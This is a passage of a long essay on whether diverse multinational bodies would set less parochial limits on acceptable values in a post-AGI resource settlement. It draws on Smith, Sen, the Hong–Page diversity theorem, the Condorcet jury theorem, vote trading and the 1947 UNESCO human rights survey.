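# Whether diverse multinational bodies set less parochial limits on acceptable values

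## What makes a limit on values parochial, and why outsiders might correct it

People disagree about what a good future would contain, and advanced AI may force them to settle parts of that disagreement for a very long time. The research group Forethought studies the transition to such AI. Its *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several matters that could become locked in once artificial general intelligence exists, including how resources beyond Earth are divided, what legal rights digital beings have and whether a permanent world government is created.

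One way to live with the disagreement is to give each value system a share of the resources and let its holders trade with the others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a society where most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each side would then get a future close to the best it can imagine.

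A settlement of this kind needs a limit on which values it accepts, because some people value domination, or cruelty for its own sake, and few others would want them to control a galaxy. Someone therefore has to make exclusion decisions, which deny a value system a share of resources, or a voice, in the settlement. One proposal gives this job to a diverse multinational body, in the hope that people from many cultures will catch each other's local prejudices.

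In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), the philosopher William MacAskill contrasts "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" values with open-minded and ecumenical ones, and urges society towards the ecumenical kind if lock-in is coming either way. This contrast gives little help to anyone who has to rule on a particular value system, which requires a definition of "parochial". Here, a limit on acceptable values is parochial if it rests on one group's local outlook and would not survive scrutiny by informed outsiders. A limit that began in one place and holds up under scrutiny is not parochial in this sense, and neither is a bad limit that every society on Earth arrived at separately.

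### Four tests, and where they fail

Nobody can tell whether a limit is parochial just by reading it, so a critic has to rely on indirect signs. Four are available.

Under the scrutiny test, which is the closest to the definition, a limit is parochial if informed people with no attachment to the local custom would reject it. Choosing those people is difficult, because outsiders may share the prejudice in question, know too little about the circumstances, or have a stake in the answer. In a settlement over resources, for example, the people judging the limit may gain what an excluded party forfeits.

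Under the recomposition test, a limit is parochial if a body with different members would not set the same limit. The test is practical because people can run it by giving the same question to several panels. But if the organisers recruit every panel from one pool, such as diplomats or law professors, the panels may agree only because their members share a background. A sound limit can also fail the test if the new members reject it because they have something to hide.

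The headcount test treats a limit as parochial if few traditions endorse it. The test is easy to apply, since most of the doctrines are written down, but it can mislead badly. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith pointed out that almost all the states of ancient Greece allowed parents to abandon newborn infants to hunger or wild animals. A proposal to ban the practice would have seemed eccentric there, and a headcount would have classed the ban as parochial. The result also depends on how traditions are divided, and it can miss practical agreement, because people may accept the same norm for incompatible reasons (John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus).

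The last test is regret, under which a limit is parochial if the successors of the people who set it come to repudiate it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives grounds for taking this test seriously. It argues that every generation has had confident ideas of the perfect society and has been wrong in ways its descendants found obvious, so a utopia designed today would probably look abhorrent to later and wiser people. Regret is strong evidence, but it comes after the decision, which is too late if the decision was irreversible. The limit also partly shapes the successors who judge it, since excluding a value system leaves fewer people who would regret its loss.

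These tests can contradict each other. A Greek ban on abandoning infants would have looked parochial both by headcount and to a panel recruited from other Greek cities, but by the regret test, the mistake was allowing the practice.

### From Smith's spectator to Sen's open impartiality

The philosophical case for outsiders starts from Smith's account of moral judgment. Smith holds that we approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in that person's situation and find that we share the feelings behind it. Self-love distorts our judgment of our own conduct, so his remedy is to imagine how an impartial spectator, an observer with nothing at stake, would respond.

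Smith also gave a chapter of the book to how custom distorts such judgments. His gravest example is infanticide, which custom had made so familiar that even the philosophers accepted it. Aristotle recommended it in many cases, and Plato nowhere objected. A lighter example, from a companion chapter on custom and beauty, is the practice among some North American peoples of pressing their children's heads between boards. Europeans called this barbarous without considering that European ladies had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar square shape, despite the known harm to their health.

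Smith thought there were limits to custom's power over moral judgment. He held that no upbringing could make a Nero seem admirable, and that custom does little to corrupt people's general sense of good character but most distorts their judgments of particular practices. This matters for exclusion decisions because a body will often encounter an unfamiliar value system as a list of particular practices, such as how its holders treat children, animals or the dead.

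The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, turned Smith's idea into an argument about who should take part in moral discussion. Sen took from Smith the demand that people look at their own sentiments from "a certain distance" and "with the eyes of other people". The argument rests on a distinction Sen drew in an earlier article, *Open and Closed Impartiality* (2002). Closed impartiality means consulting only the members of a fixed group, which Sen calls the focal group, while open impartiality means also consulting people outside it.

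Sen's main example of the closed kind is Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which the members of a society choose its principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in the society they will occupy. The veil removes each person's reason to favour himself but not the prejudices that all of them share, a defect Sen named procedural parochialism. He also found that a closed group may neglect outsiders whom its decision affects, and that its reasoning may become incoherent when the decision changes who belongs to the group. A settlement over the long-run future would have both of these problems in an extreme form. Those whose values were excluded would have to live with a ruling they had no say in, and the ruling would help determine which people and other minds come to exist.

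To illustrate the use of distance, Sen pairs the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban with the frequent use of capital punishment in parts of the United States. He does so deliberately, because he holds that scrutiny across borders can matter as much in rich societies as in poor ones.

Put as steps, the argument for a diverse body runs like this:

1. People learn much of their moral judgment from the customs around them.
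2. Discussion inside a group tends to expose a bias that favours some members over others, because the losers object. It tends to leave alone a bias that everyone shares, because nobody present objects.
3. People raised elsewhere see the custom as one option among several, and so as something that needs a reason.
4. If they have good information and can speak freely, they will ask for the reason, and a limit that rests on habit alone will not have one.
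5. A body whose members come from many societies makes this questioning part of the decision. It should therefore set fewer parochial limits.

The first three steps are plausible, and ancient Athens is a fair illustration of them. Step 4 requires information and freedom, which real bodies often lack. Step 5 is the largest jump, because Sen was writing about public discussion that anyone may join and that need never end in a vote. A body has a fixed number of seats and a deadline, and its members can bargain, keep quiet or defer to whoever funds it. Whether their errors cancel out depends partly on whether they err independently, a condition made precise by theorems on group judgment.

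Scholars also dispute whether Smith's work supports Sen's argument. On one reading, the impartial spectator's judgments are little more than those of one's neighbours with self-interest removed, so an Athenian who consulted it would have got the prevailing Athenian view. Sen's reading is "somewhat unfaithful", according to *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, defends Smith by arguing that outsiders help shape our consciences, so contact with them lets us revise our prejudices. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, defends Rawls, arguing that his theory has plenty of room for open impartiality.

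These objections need not defeat the proposal for a multinational body. If people imagine a spectator who shares their own society's prejudices, that is a reason to include actual foreigners in the body.

Smith's own record fits less well with the idea that outsiders can correct parochial values. He saw through his own society's custom of slavery from within, describing the slave trade as the subjection of "nations of heroes" to the refuse of Europe's jails. But he was confidently wrong about the peoples of North America, calling them savages and asserting that barbarians necessarily acquire habits of falsehood. His distance from them did not help him, because he relied on other people's reports and had so little information.

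### Shared blind spots and local truths

Open impartiality can correct a blind spot only if some societies don't share it. Smith believed that infanticide prevailed among all the "savage nations" of his day as well as in Greece. If that was roughly right, an ancient congress of peoples might well have endorsed it. The treatment of digital minds may be a present-day example of a shared blind spot. Forethought considers a future in which most people care little about their welfare. A body with a seat for every nation might not correct this, since it would still consist entirely of humans now alive.

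A different objection is that a limit can be local in origin and still be correct. Sen himself gives good examples, though he uses them to show that the West has no monopoly on tolerance. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka required religious sects to show restraint in speech and due honour to the other side when they debated. These rules were one ruler's policy in one part of the world, but that is no reason to reject them.

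Sen replies to such worries by distinguishing two senses of "accepted" values. They can be the values that dominate in a society, however repressive it is, or those that would gain support there if people could discuss them openly, learn how others live and disagree with established views without fear. Only the second sense counts for Sen. Being non-partisan means respecting the participation of people from anywhere on Earth, not accepting whatever priorities now prevail under censorship.

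Asking whether a norm survives discussion answers the point about origins, since the norm may start anywhere. It also shows what is wrong with the headcount test. It only partly answers the blind-spot objection. Discussion brings in arguments and facts as well as existing opinions, so a view that no culture now holds could in principle win, but nothing guarantees that anyone will raise it.

The reply also has a drawback, because nobody can observe what people would endorse under conditions they do not have. A body that rules on what "would survive" free discussion can easily substitute its own convictions. An observer can, however, check whether members had access to the relevant facts and could dissent without punishment at home. Sen also accepts that open reasoning will leave some disputes unsettled, and does not see this as a problem for a theory of human rights. But an exclusion decision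 cannot be left unsettled, because the body must either grant the share or refuse it.

Sen also observes that criticism a government calls foreign often matches what dissenters inside the country are saying. He writes that describing Iranian dissidents jailed by an authoritarian government as ambassadors of Western values adds insult to injury. In choosing a body's members, variety within countries may therefore matter as much as variety between them, and a body with one official representative per country will reflect little of the variety within each.

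The political theorist Charles Beitz has examined the charge that human rights are parochial, which usually means that the list of rights fits some cultures' ideas of justice better than others. The charge has force only if human rights should stand in the same relation to every culture's idea of justice, and Sen reports that Beitz rejects that assumption. Beitz justifies human rights by their role in international relations. On his "practical conception", calling something a human right means that institutions which fail to protect it are defective, and that outside efforts to promote reform are legitimate and sometimes obligatory. If Beitz is right, a critic who shows that a right is partisan must also show that outsiders lack good reason to press it on a society that does not accept it. Sen also rejects the assumption, but asks how anyone is to judge whether that role in international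 relations is acceptable, and his answer is again open discussion.

Beitz's approach makes exclusion harder to justify. If the case for a norm depends on the actions it is used to justify, reasons strong enough to support criticism or aid may be far too weak to support denying someone a share of the future, possibly for ever.

### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

The danger discussed so far is wrongful exclusion, where a body shuts out a value system that deserved a share. A body can also make the opposite error, wrongful inclusion, by admitting a value system that did not deserve one.

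Suppose 100 value systems are considered for a share and 10 of them do not deserve one. One body admits all 100, so it makes no wrongful exclusions and 10 wrongful inclusions. Another body excludes 12, 8 rightly and 4 wrongly, so it makes 4 wrongful exclusions and 2 wrongful inclusions. Anyone who counted only wrongful exclusions would call the first body perfect, although it exercised no judgment.

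If excluding a value requires a two-thirds vote, a diverse body may exclude fewer values simply because its members disagree more. A short list of exclusions would then show that the body is lenient, but not whether it can tell which values deserve exclusion. To show better judgment, a diverse body would have to make fewer errors of one kind, either excluding acceptable values or allowing unacceptable ones, without a matching rise in the other.

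How much harm each error does depends on facts about the future that nobody yet knows. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* offers a rough model of the stakes. Champions of rare value systems may hold an insight that everyone else would endorse on reflection, so excluding them could leave everyone worse off. But a larger group is also more likely to include "destroyers", who would wreck a great deal of value if they could, for instance by starting a wasteful race to grab space. In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The author guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. On that guess, the model implies that adding people to the group that holds power helps until it numbers about 10,000 and does harm after that.

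If one person in a million is a destroyer, a random group of 10,000 people has about a 99 per cent chance of including none. For a random group of a million, the chance is about 37 per cent.

The author acknowledges that the inputs are guesses and thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone. But in the model, the main question is whether enforcement can confine a bad party to its own share. If it can, a wrongful inclusion loses roughly that share, so a body can be generous. If one party can ruin everyone else's share, a single wrongful inclusion may do more harm than many wrongful exclusions.

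Threats add to the drawbacks of inclusion. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. People with better values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to those who are willing. But Forethought also describes a danger of wrongful exclusion, in which a majority bans things that it does not much care about and that a minority values highly.

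### Who might sit on such a body

"A diverse multinational body" could describe several quite different institutions, and the argument from outsiders applies to each in its own way.

The members of a multinational body may be states. The leading example is the Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006 and consists of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly. Diplomats speak and vote there for their governments. In Sen's terms, they bring the values that dominate at home, or at least those their governments want to display.

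The members may instead be independent experts. The Human Rights Committee, despite the similar name, is a separate body of this type. Its 18 members monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as free expression and a fair trial. The states that have joined the treaty elect them, but they serve as individuals and take no instructions, so they can disagree with their own governments. However, human rights experts from different countries may have read the same books, so choosing members of many nationalities does not guarantee a wide range of outlooks.

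In a multistakeholder forum, companies, civil society groups, technical experts and governments all take part. Several of the bodies that run the internet work this way. Such a forum can include dissenters whom a government would leave out of its delegation, but it can also end up made up mostly of people who have the money and time to attend.

Sortition, the last of the four methods, means choosing members by lottery, usually adjusted so that they match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. It comes closest to representing the variety within countries as well as between them. But the members may know nothing about the value system they are considering, so much depends on who briefs them.

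## What the mathematics of group judgment says about diverse bodies

The philosophical case for outsiders has a mathematical counterpart. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe conditions under which a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individuals. They summarize the result as "diversity trumps ability", and some political theorists have used it to argue that large, varied assemblies make better decisions than panels of experts.

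### The Hong–Page theorem

The model starts with a set of possible solutions to a problem. Each has a value, and exactly one is best. A problem solver is a search rule: it starts at one solution, looks for something better and stops somewhere. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- All solvers value the solutions in the same way.
- No solver stops at a solution worse than the one it started from, and repeating the search from the stopping point gains nothing.
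- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver would move from it to another.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.
- A group gets stuck only where every one of its members is stuck.

Hong and Page consider solvers drawn at random from a pool that can supply any number of copies of each. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group does better than an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger draw. The random group is varied enough that when one member gets stuck, another can always improve the solution. The top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever it does.

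*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers, small enough to check by hand. The table shows where each solver stops from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
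| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every start is equally likely, solver 1 is the best of the three, averaging 3/4 while the other two average 11/16. But when solver 1 starts from a, it goes to b and stays there, and ten copies of it would do the same. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d, the best solution. Together, the two can reach d from any start.

Romaniega mistakenly adds that no group in this example can outperform solver 1 without including it. Solvers 2 and 3 together get as far as c from either a or b, so they average 13/16. Two weaker solvers with different search rules can therefore beat the best one, which is the more interesting part of Hong and Page's idea.

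Hong and Page also ran simulations. They placed 2,000 points on a circle, gave each a random value up to 100, and let each solver check three positions up to 12 steps ahead. Teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, while teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. With 20 solvers in each team, the gap narrowed, with averages of 93.78 and 94.72, because the larger team of top performers was itself more varied.

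Hong and Page model what they call functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. Nationality may correlate with these differences, but it is not the same thing. Hong and Page also warn that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict and less trust, which their model leaves out.

### Objections and replies

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, is the best-known attack on the theorem. It begins by showing that the theorem was false as published. If b and c have equal value, one solver can move from b to c and another from c to b. This satisfies the assumption that some solver always moves, but no solver reaches d.

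In a reply that Romaniega quotes, Kuehn called this a hiccup that a tie-breaking rule would fix, since a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still reaches the cashier. As Romaniega answers, this misses the point because a tie-breaking rule only chooses between b and c. To repair the theorem, one can assume that no two solutions have equal value, or that somebody can always find a strict improvement.

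Thompson's second objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. If a die is thrown 50 times to choose a group from six solvers, the group will almost certainly include all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and the 50 best solvers drawn are kept, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same one. The theorem therefore compares everybody working together with one member working alone. It already assumes that everybody together succeeds and that the one member sometimes fails. Unlike these copies, ten real experts differ from each other and can divide up a job.

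Romaniega goes further by changing the assumptions. If one member of a highly varied group makes things worse at just one point, the group can get stuck in a cycle there, while a less varied group that never makes a mistake reaches the best solution. Romaniega does not claim that this reversed theorem describes society either, but it shows how much the original conclusion depended on assuming that no member ever makes things worse.

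The simulation does not depend on the theorem, so it needs a separate answer. Thompson reproduced the result but found that teams chosen for the greatest possible diversity did worse than the typical random team, and concluded that randomness explained the result. Singer replied in 2019 that Hong and Page had measured diversity badly, and that what matters is how much of the range of search rules a team's members cover between them. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, considers Thompson's point about randomness answered.

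Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, and Grim and colleagues (2019) argue that the "best" solvers in Hong and Page's models are not experts in any normal sense, because a solver that does well on one random set of values is not especially likely to do well on the next. When these researchers modelled expertise that carries over between problems, diverse groups outperformed expert groups only if the pool of available ideas was wide enough. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

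The remaining result establishes only a possibility. In the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson's modest version, it is not a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals. This is useful when choosing members for a body, but it is far from a reason to expect a varied body to judge well.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore draws much broader conclusions from the theorem. She argues that cognitive diversity matters more to a group than individual ability, and that nobody can predict which political problems will arise, so including everyone is the most efficient way to get the diversity a society will need. Where that is impractical, she favours replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones. She described it as remarkable that a random group could beat "a bunch of Einsteins". But as Romaniega points out, the theorem assumes that any number of Einsteins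 do no better than one. Its assumptions also imply that a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the right answer, whereas Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

The theorem cannot apply to a yes-or-no ruling on whether to exclude a value system. Weymark (2015) proved in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that its assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options, one of them right. The theorem assumes that somebody can move from the wrong option to the right one, and that nobody ever moves the other way. That person would always get the right answer, but the theorem also assumes that no one does. It could still apply to the earlier work of drafting a limit, where there are many possible wordings.

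### When members value different things

The first assumption on the list is hard to satisfy even at the drafting stage. Hong and Page's example of a problem is designing a petrol engine, where everyone can agree that a more efficient engine is better. But members of a body that makes exclusion decisions disagree about what counts as better, and the body exists because they do.

Without a shared ranking, a second member's different outlook may not improve the result, as the four-solution example shows. Suppose a to d are draft lists of unacceptable values, and the second member thinks c is worse than b. Starting from a, the first member proposes b. The second member has thought of c but rejects it, so they stop at b, where the first member would have stopped alone.

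Romaniega relates this to a dispute in political philosophy. Rawls accepted that reasonable people rank many things differently, but thought they could agree on the best basic principles of justice. Gerald Gaus doubted even that, because people with different standards will apply the same test and get different answers. Neither view gives Hong and Page the single ranking they need. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, questions a closely related "oracle assumption", that people will recognise a better solution when they see it.

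Two weaker versions of the idea are more plausible. In the first, the body separates questions of fact from questions of value. Members who disagree about religion may still share a standard for deciding whether a sect prevents its children from leaving, or whether a proposed safeguard would work. On such questions, a member with unusual knowledge can make progress when the others are stuck.

The second version lets the body adopt a new draft only if every member finds it at least as good as the old one. A more varied membership proposes more drafts, but each new set of values also adds another veto, and the result depends on the first draft. This is a sensible way to reach a compromise, but it does not guarantee that the agreed limits are less parochial than those a single society would have written.

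### Fifteen votes and two kinds of error

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, suits exclusion decisions better because it deals with votes between two options. In the version given in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025), an odd number of people vote independently, one option is correct, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

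The theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, but members don't have to share values. Someone who denies that any value system objectively deserves exclusion could define "correct" as the ruling that informed outsiders would uphold on reflection. If there is no standard independent of the vote, the theorem does not apply.

If 15 independent members are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 79% of the time. With 101 such members, the figure rises to about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further. An outsider's judgment of an unfamiliar way of life can be worse than a coin toss, as Smith's confident errors about the peoples of North America illustrate.

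A body that worries about wrongful exclusion may demand more than a simple majority. For 15 members who are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the results are:

| Votes needed to exclude | Acceptable value systems wrongly excluded | Unacceptable value systems rightly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 9% |

Raising the requirement from 8 votes to 10 nearly eliminates wrongful exclusions without improving the members' judgment, but the body then admits most of the value systems it should keep out.

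The stricter rule can still be worth having when most candidates are acceptable. In the earlier case of 100 value systems, 10 of them undeserving, a body using a simple majority would exclude about 27, 19 of them wrongly. If exclusion takes 10 votes, the body would exclude about 7, 3 of them wrongly, but would admit 6 of the 10 undeserving ones. The better choice depends on how much damage a bad party can do with its share.

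A two-thirds rule has a less obvious drawback in a large body. If 150 members each recognise an unacceptable value system 60% of the time, about 90 will vote to exclude it, but the rule requires 100. They will reach that number only about 6% of the time. Under simple majority rule, by contrast, a larger membership reduces both kinds of error, provided that the members err independently.

### A prejudice that members share

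Members who share a prejudice do not err independently. In the extreme case where all 15 always vote alike, the body is right 60% of the time, as often as a single member, and enlarging it to 1,000 does not make it more accurate.

Partial dependence can be worse. Karge models it with an "opinion leader", an outside influence that each voter follows with some probability instead of judging independently. A prejudice shared by all the members can have the same effect. Suppose each member follows it one time in five, and it favors the wrong answer on a certain question. A member is then right only by judging both independently and correctly, which happens 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The majority in a body of 15 is right about 44% of the time, and in a body of 1,001 only about 10%.

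If members would otherwise be right 60% of the time, a large enough body will overcome the prejudice as long as they follow it less than one time in six. Above that rate, adding members makes the error more likely. Karge's general condition is that the probability of following the influence must be below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin by which a member's own judgment favours the right option over the wrong one. Here Δp is 60% minus 40%, or 0.2, which gives the threshold of one in six.

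Karge uses this model to build a voting version of "diversity trumps ability", in which a group is more diverse when its members are less likely to follow the common influence. In the example, raising each member's accuracy from 60% to 65% would raise the chance of a correct vote from 48% to 52%. Reducing the chance of following the prejudice from 20% to about 13% would have the same effect. This is the most useful version of the claim for exclusion decisions. It gives a reason to recruit from many cultures only when a prejudice is local, and prejudice about digital minds may be shared by every culture.

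However, members' independence from one another is of little use if they are poorly informed. Duijf simulated teams of nine deciding between two options, with each member consulting five of 13 or 17 sources. The expert team had the members with the best sources, and the diverse teams had members whose sources overlapped least. The experts relied on so many of the same sources that their team did at most 1.7 percentage points better than its best member. They still beat the diverse teams when the sources' average accuracy was 55% or 60%, but lost to them when it was 70% or 75%.

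So variety helped when there was plenty of decent information to combine, and hurt when it brought in bad information. Duijf concludes that small citizens' assemblies should put expertise first if the goal is accuracy. That advice depends on a rough estimate of how competent voters are, and a good briefing could change the conclusion. But a body judging a small and distant community might well have only hearsay and hostile reports to rely on, and adding members would then just bring in more hearsay.

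Errors must also lie in different directions to cancel. Suppose a body has to set a minimum age at which people may bind themselves to a closed community, and the right answer is 16. Two members who propose 14 and 18 average 16. If someone who proposes 22 replaces the second member, the pair is more diverse but averages 18. A second theorem of Page's, often quoted in favour of diversity, is that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Landemore took this to mean that a unit of diversity is worth as much as a unit of ability. As Romaniega objects, nobody can add diversity while holding the average error fixed, because both depend on the same estimates. In the example, replacing 18 with 22 raised the variance from 4 to 16, but it also raised the average squared error from 4 to 20.

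### How vote trading adds prejudices together

Everything so far assumes that members vote for what they believe is right. Representatives of states and other organised interests also bargain, as they do over treaty texts, and bargaining can make a varied membership a disadvantage.

Suppose the 15 members belong to three blocs of five, and banning a value system takes 10 votes. Each bloc wants to ban one value system that offends its own local outlook. A ban is worth +3 to the bloc that wants it and −1 to each of the other two, who see no good reason for it. If the members vote on each ban separately, every ban fails 5 to 10. But if the blocs combine all three bans in one package, each bloc gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1, and the package passes 15 to 0.

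The two-thirds requirement does nothing here, although it was very effective against independent mistakes. Two blocs can even meet it without the third, because together they have exactly 10 votes. By trading support for each other's bans, they gain 2 each, while the bloc left out loses 2. The diverse body therefore adopts two or three parochial limits, whereas a body drawn entirely from one bloc would have adopted one.

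Stronger objections from the other blocs do not always prevent this. If each ban harms each of the other blocs by 2 instead of 1, the package of three leaves every bloc worse off and fails. But two blocs can still gain 1 each by agreeing to pass only their own bans, while the third loses 4. The body then adopts two bans that do its members more harm than good overall. This total also leaves out the harm to people whose values are banned, who may have no seat on the body.

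Much therefore depends on the voting procedure. If members vote on each ban separately and in secret, a bloc cannot check whether its partners kept their side of a bargain, so trades become risky. But secrecy also prevents the public from finding out who voted for an indefensible ban. Requiring a written reason for each exclusion would allow votes to remain public and still make trades harder, because members could not publicly justify a ban by saying that their partners wanted it.

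## Agreement on norms without agreement on reasons

Requiring written reasons makes vote trading harder, but the members of a diverse body may all want to exclude the same value system and still be unable to write an explanation that everyone could sign. One member might object because the value system breaks God's law, another because it overrides people's choices. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, "consensus" theorists hold that a public justification must consist of reasons that people share or can at least access, while "convergence" theorists let each person accept a rule for their own reasons.

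The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain famously argued that people can agree on human rights without sharing reasons for them. In his introduction to UNESCO's *Human Rights* (1949), a collection of essays on the basis of rights, he called rational justifications indispensable and yet powerless to make people agree. He was certain that only his own justification of human rights had a firm foundation in truth, but he could still agree on the rights with people who were equally certain of a rival justification. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, quotes him as saying that people agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

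### What people agree on and what they leave open

Rawls's overlapping consensus requires more common ground than this. He was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy who hold different religious and moral beliefs but support the same basic principles. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, Catholics base those principles on natural law, while secular humanists reach the same or similar principles on other grounds. The principles form a political conception of justice, which citizens can use to justify their institutions to each other. Citizens therefore share some reasons for their institutions and disagree only about what justifies the principles themselves.

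Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasted this kind of support with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that rests on self-interest or group interest alone and depends on lucky circumstances to survive. Blocs that trade support for each other's bans have only a modus vivendi, because each would drop the others' bans if it could get its own without help.

Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, applied Rawls's idea to relations between civilisations. He thought that critics of Western human rights were often objecting to a whole package, and that it would help to separate the norms of conduct, the legal forms that express them and the philosophy that justifies them. Every society condemns killing in at least some circumstances. A "right to life" puts that norm in a legal form that gives the holder a role in enforcing the right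 and, in principle, the power to waive it. Such rights played a bigger part in medieval Europe than elsewhere, and from the seventeenth century they also became the basis of a philosophy centred on individuals and their consent. A society might accept only the norm, or accept the legal form as well but reject the philosophy, though Taylor suspected that both would need some modification.

This distinction suggests that exclusion decisions should depend on how a community treats people, whatever vocabulary it uses. A community should not be excluded just because it protects its members through duties and never mentions rights. But Taylor wanted the consensus to be unforced. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports that when Taylor presented the idea at a workshop, Donald Emmerson pointed out that authoritarian states leave little room for reaching such a consensus.

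In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described three kinds of "incompletely theorized agreement". People may agree on a general principle but not on what it implies, as when they all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. They may agree on a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, but disagree about both the theory behind it and its application. Or they may agree on who should win a case, and on a modest reason for that result, without settling deeper questions. Sunstein focused on agreement about particular cases more than on general norms, because judges have to decide many cases quickly, alongside colleagues whose philosophies they may reject.

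One of Sunstein's examples is the seven-member commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Its members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they had no evidence of how small changes in sentences affected crime. They gave up looking for a theory of punishment and based the guidelines mainly on average past practice. Sunstein admits that this may have built ignorance or prejudice into the guidelines. The danger would be greater for a body deciding which values to exclude, since its nearest equivalent to past practice is the record of what societies have banned and persecuted.

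### The UNESCO survey of 1947–48

People often present Maritain's idea with a success story. In the version in *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, he assembled a Philosophers' Committee for UNESCO in 1946, and its work then moved to the Commission on Human Rights, which drafted the Universal Declaration. Some scholars make a stronger claim. In *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him in 2005 that a UNESCO survey had proved that the principles of human rights were present in all the world's cultures. The theorist's only source was a 2001 book by Mary Ann Glendon, which relied mainly on the UNESCO volume that Maritain introduced.

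Goodale went to the archives and found a much less impressive process, which he summarised in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires. It received about 60 replies. A committee of eight, which did not include Maritain, met in Paris that June to evaluate them, and UNESCO sent its report to the Commission on Human Rights in August. The Commission considered the report at a closed session in Geneva in December. Most of its members apparently did not know about UNESCO's survey, and some were angry. The Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to member states or use it in drafting the Declaration.

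The replies did not amount to a consensus either. By Goodale's count, only seven of the 57 (12%) clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Declaration, and Americans wrote six of those seven. The largest group of replies came from communists, socialists and social democrats who challenged the idea of human rights. Three of the eight committee members, including the chair, wrote essays that did the same. Only one of the 57 replies came from a woman.

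The evidence of worldwide support consisted of only three essays, by Humayun Kabir, S. V. Puntambekar and Lo Chung-Shu. Goodale reads Kabir and Puntambekar as showing that a Muslim or a Hindu could support a conventional liberal view of rights, but not as arguing that this view was consistent with Islamic or Hindu tradition.

Goodale's work shows that the survey does not prove human rights are universal and did not supply the Declaration's foundations. It does not refute Maritain's claim that people can endorse the same norm for incompatible reasons, because that claim does not depend on who answered a questionnaire in 1947. The 12% figure measures support for a particular kind of document, not agreement on norms. Someone who would rather list duties than rights, as Gandhi's reply suggested, may still condemn torture.

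Lo's essay in the UNESCO volume illustrates the difference because, if he was right, China had one of the norms long before it had the legal vocabulary. He wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed human rights in the Western way, and that the Chinese term for "rights", which literally means "power and interest", dated only from the nineteenth century. But he added that China had established very early that people were entitled to revolt against oppressive rulers.

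### Whether a shared list must be thin

A list that everyone can accept may contain very little. Jean Haesaerts, another contributor to the UNESCO volume, compared writing a declaration to squaring the circle, because it had to be definite enough to guide action and flexible enough to suit every people. The writer Michael Ignatieff, whose argument Cohen sets out to answer, concludes that human rights can be universally accepted only as a "thin" set of conditions for any life at all, mainly protection from violence.

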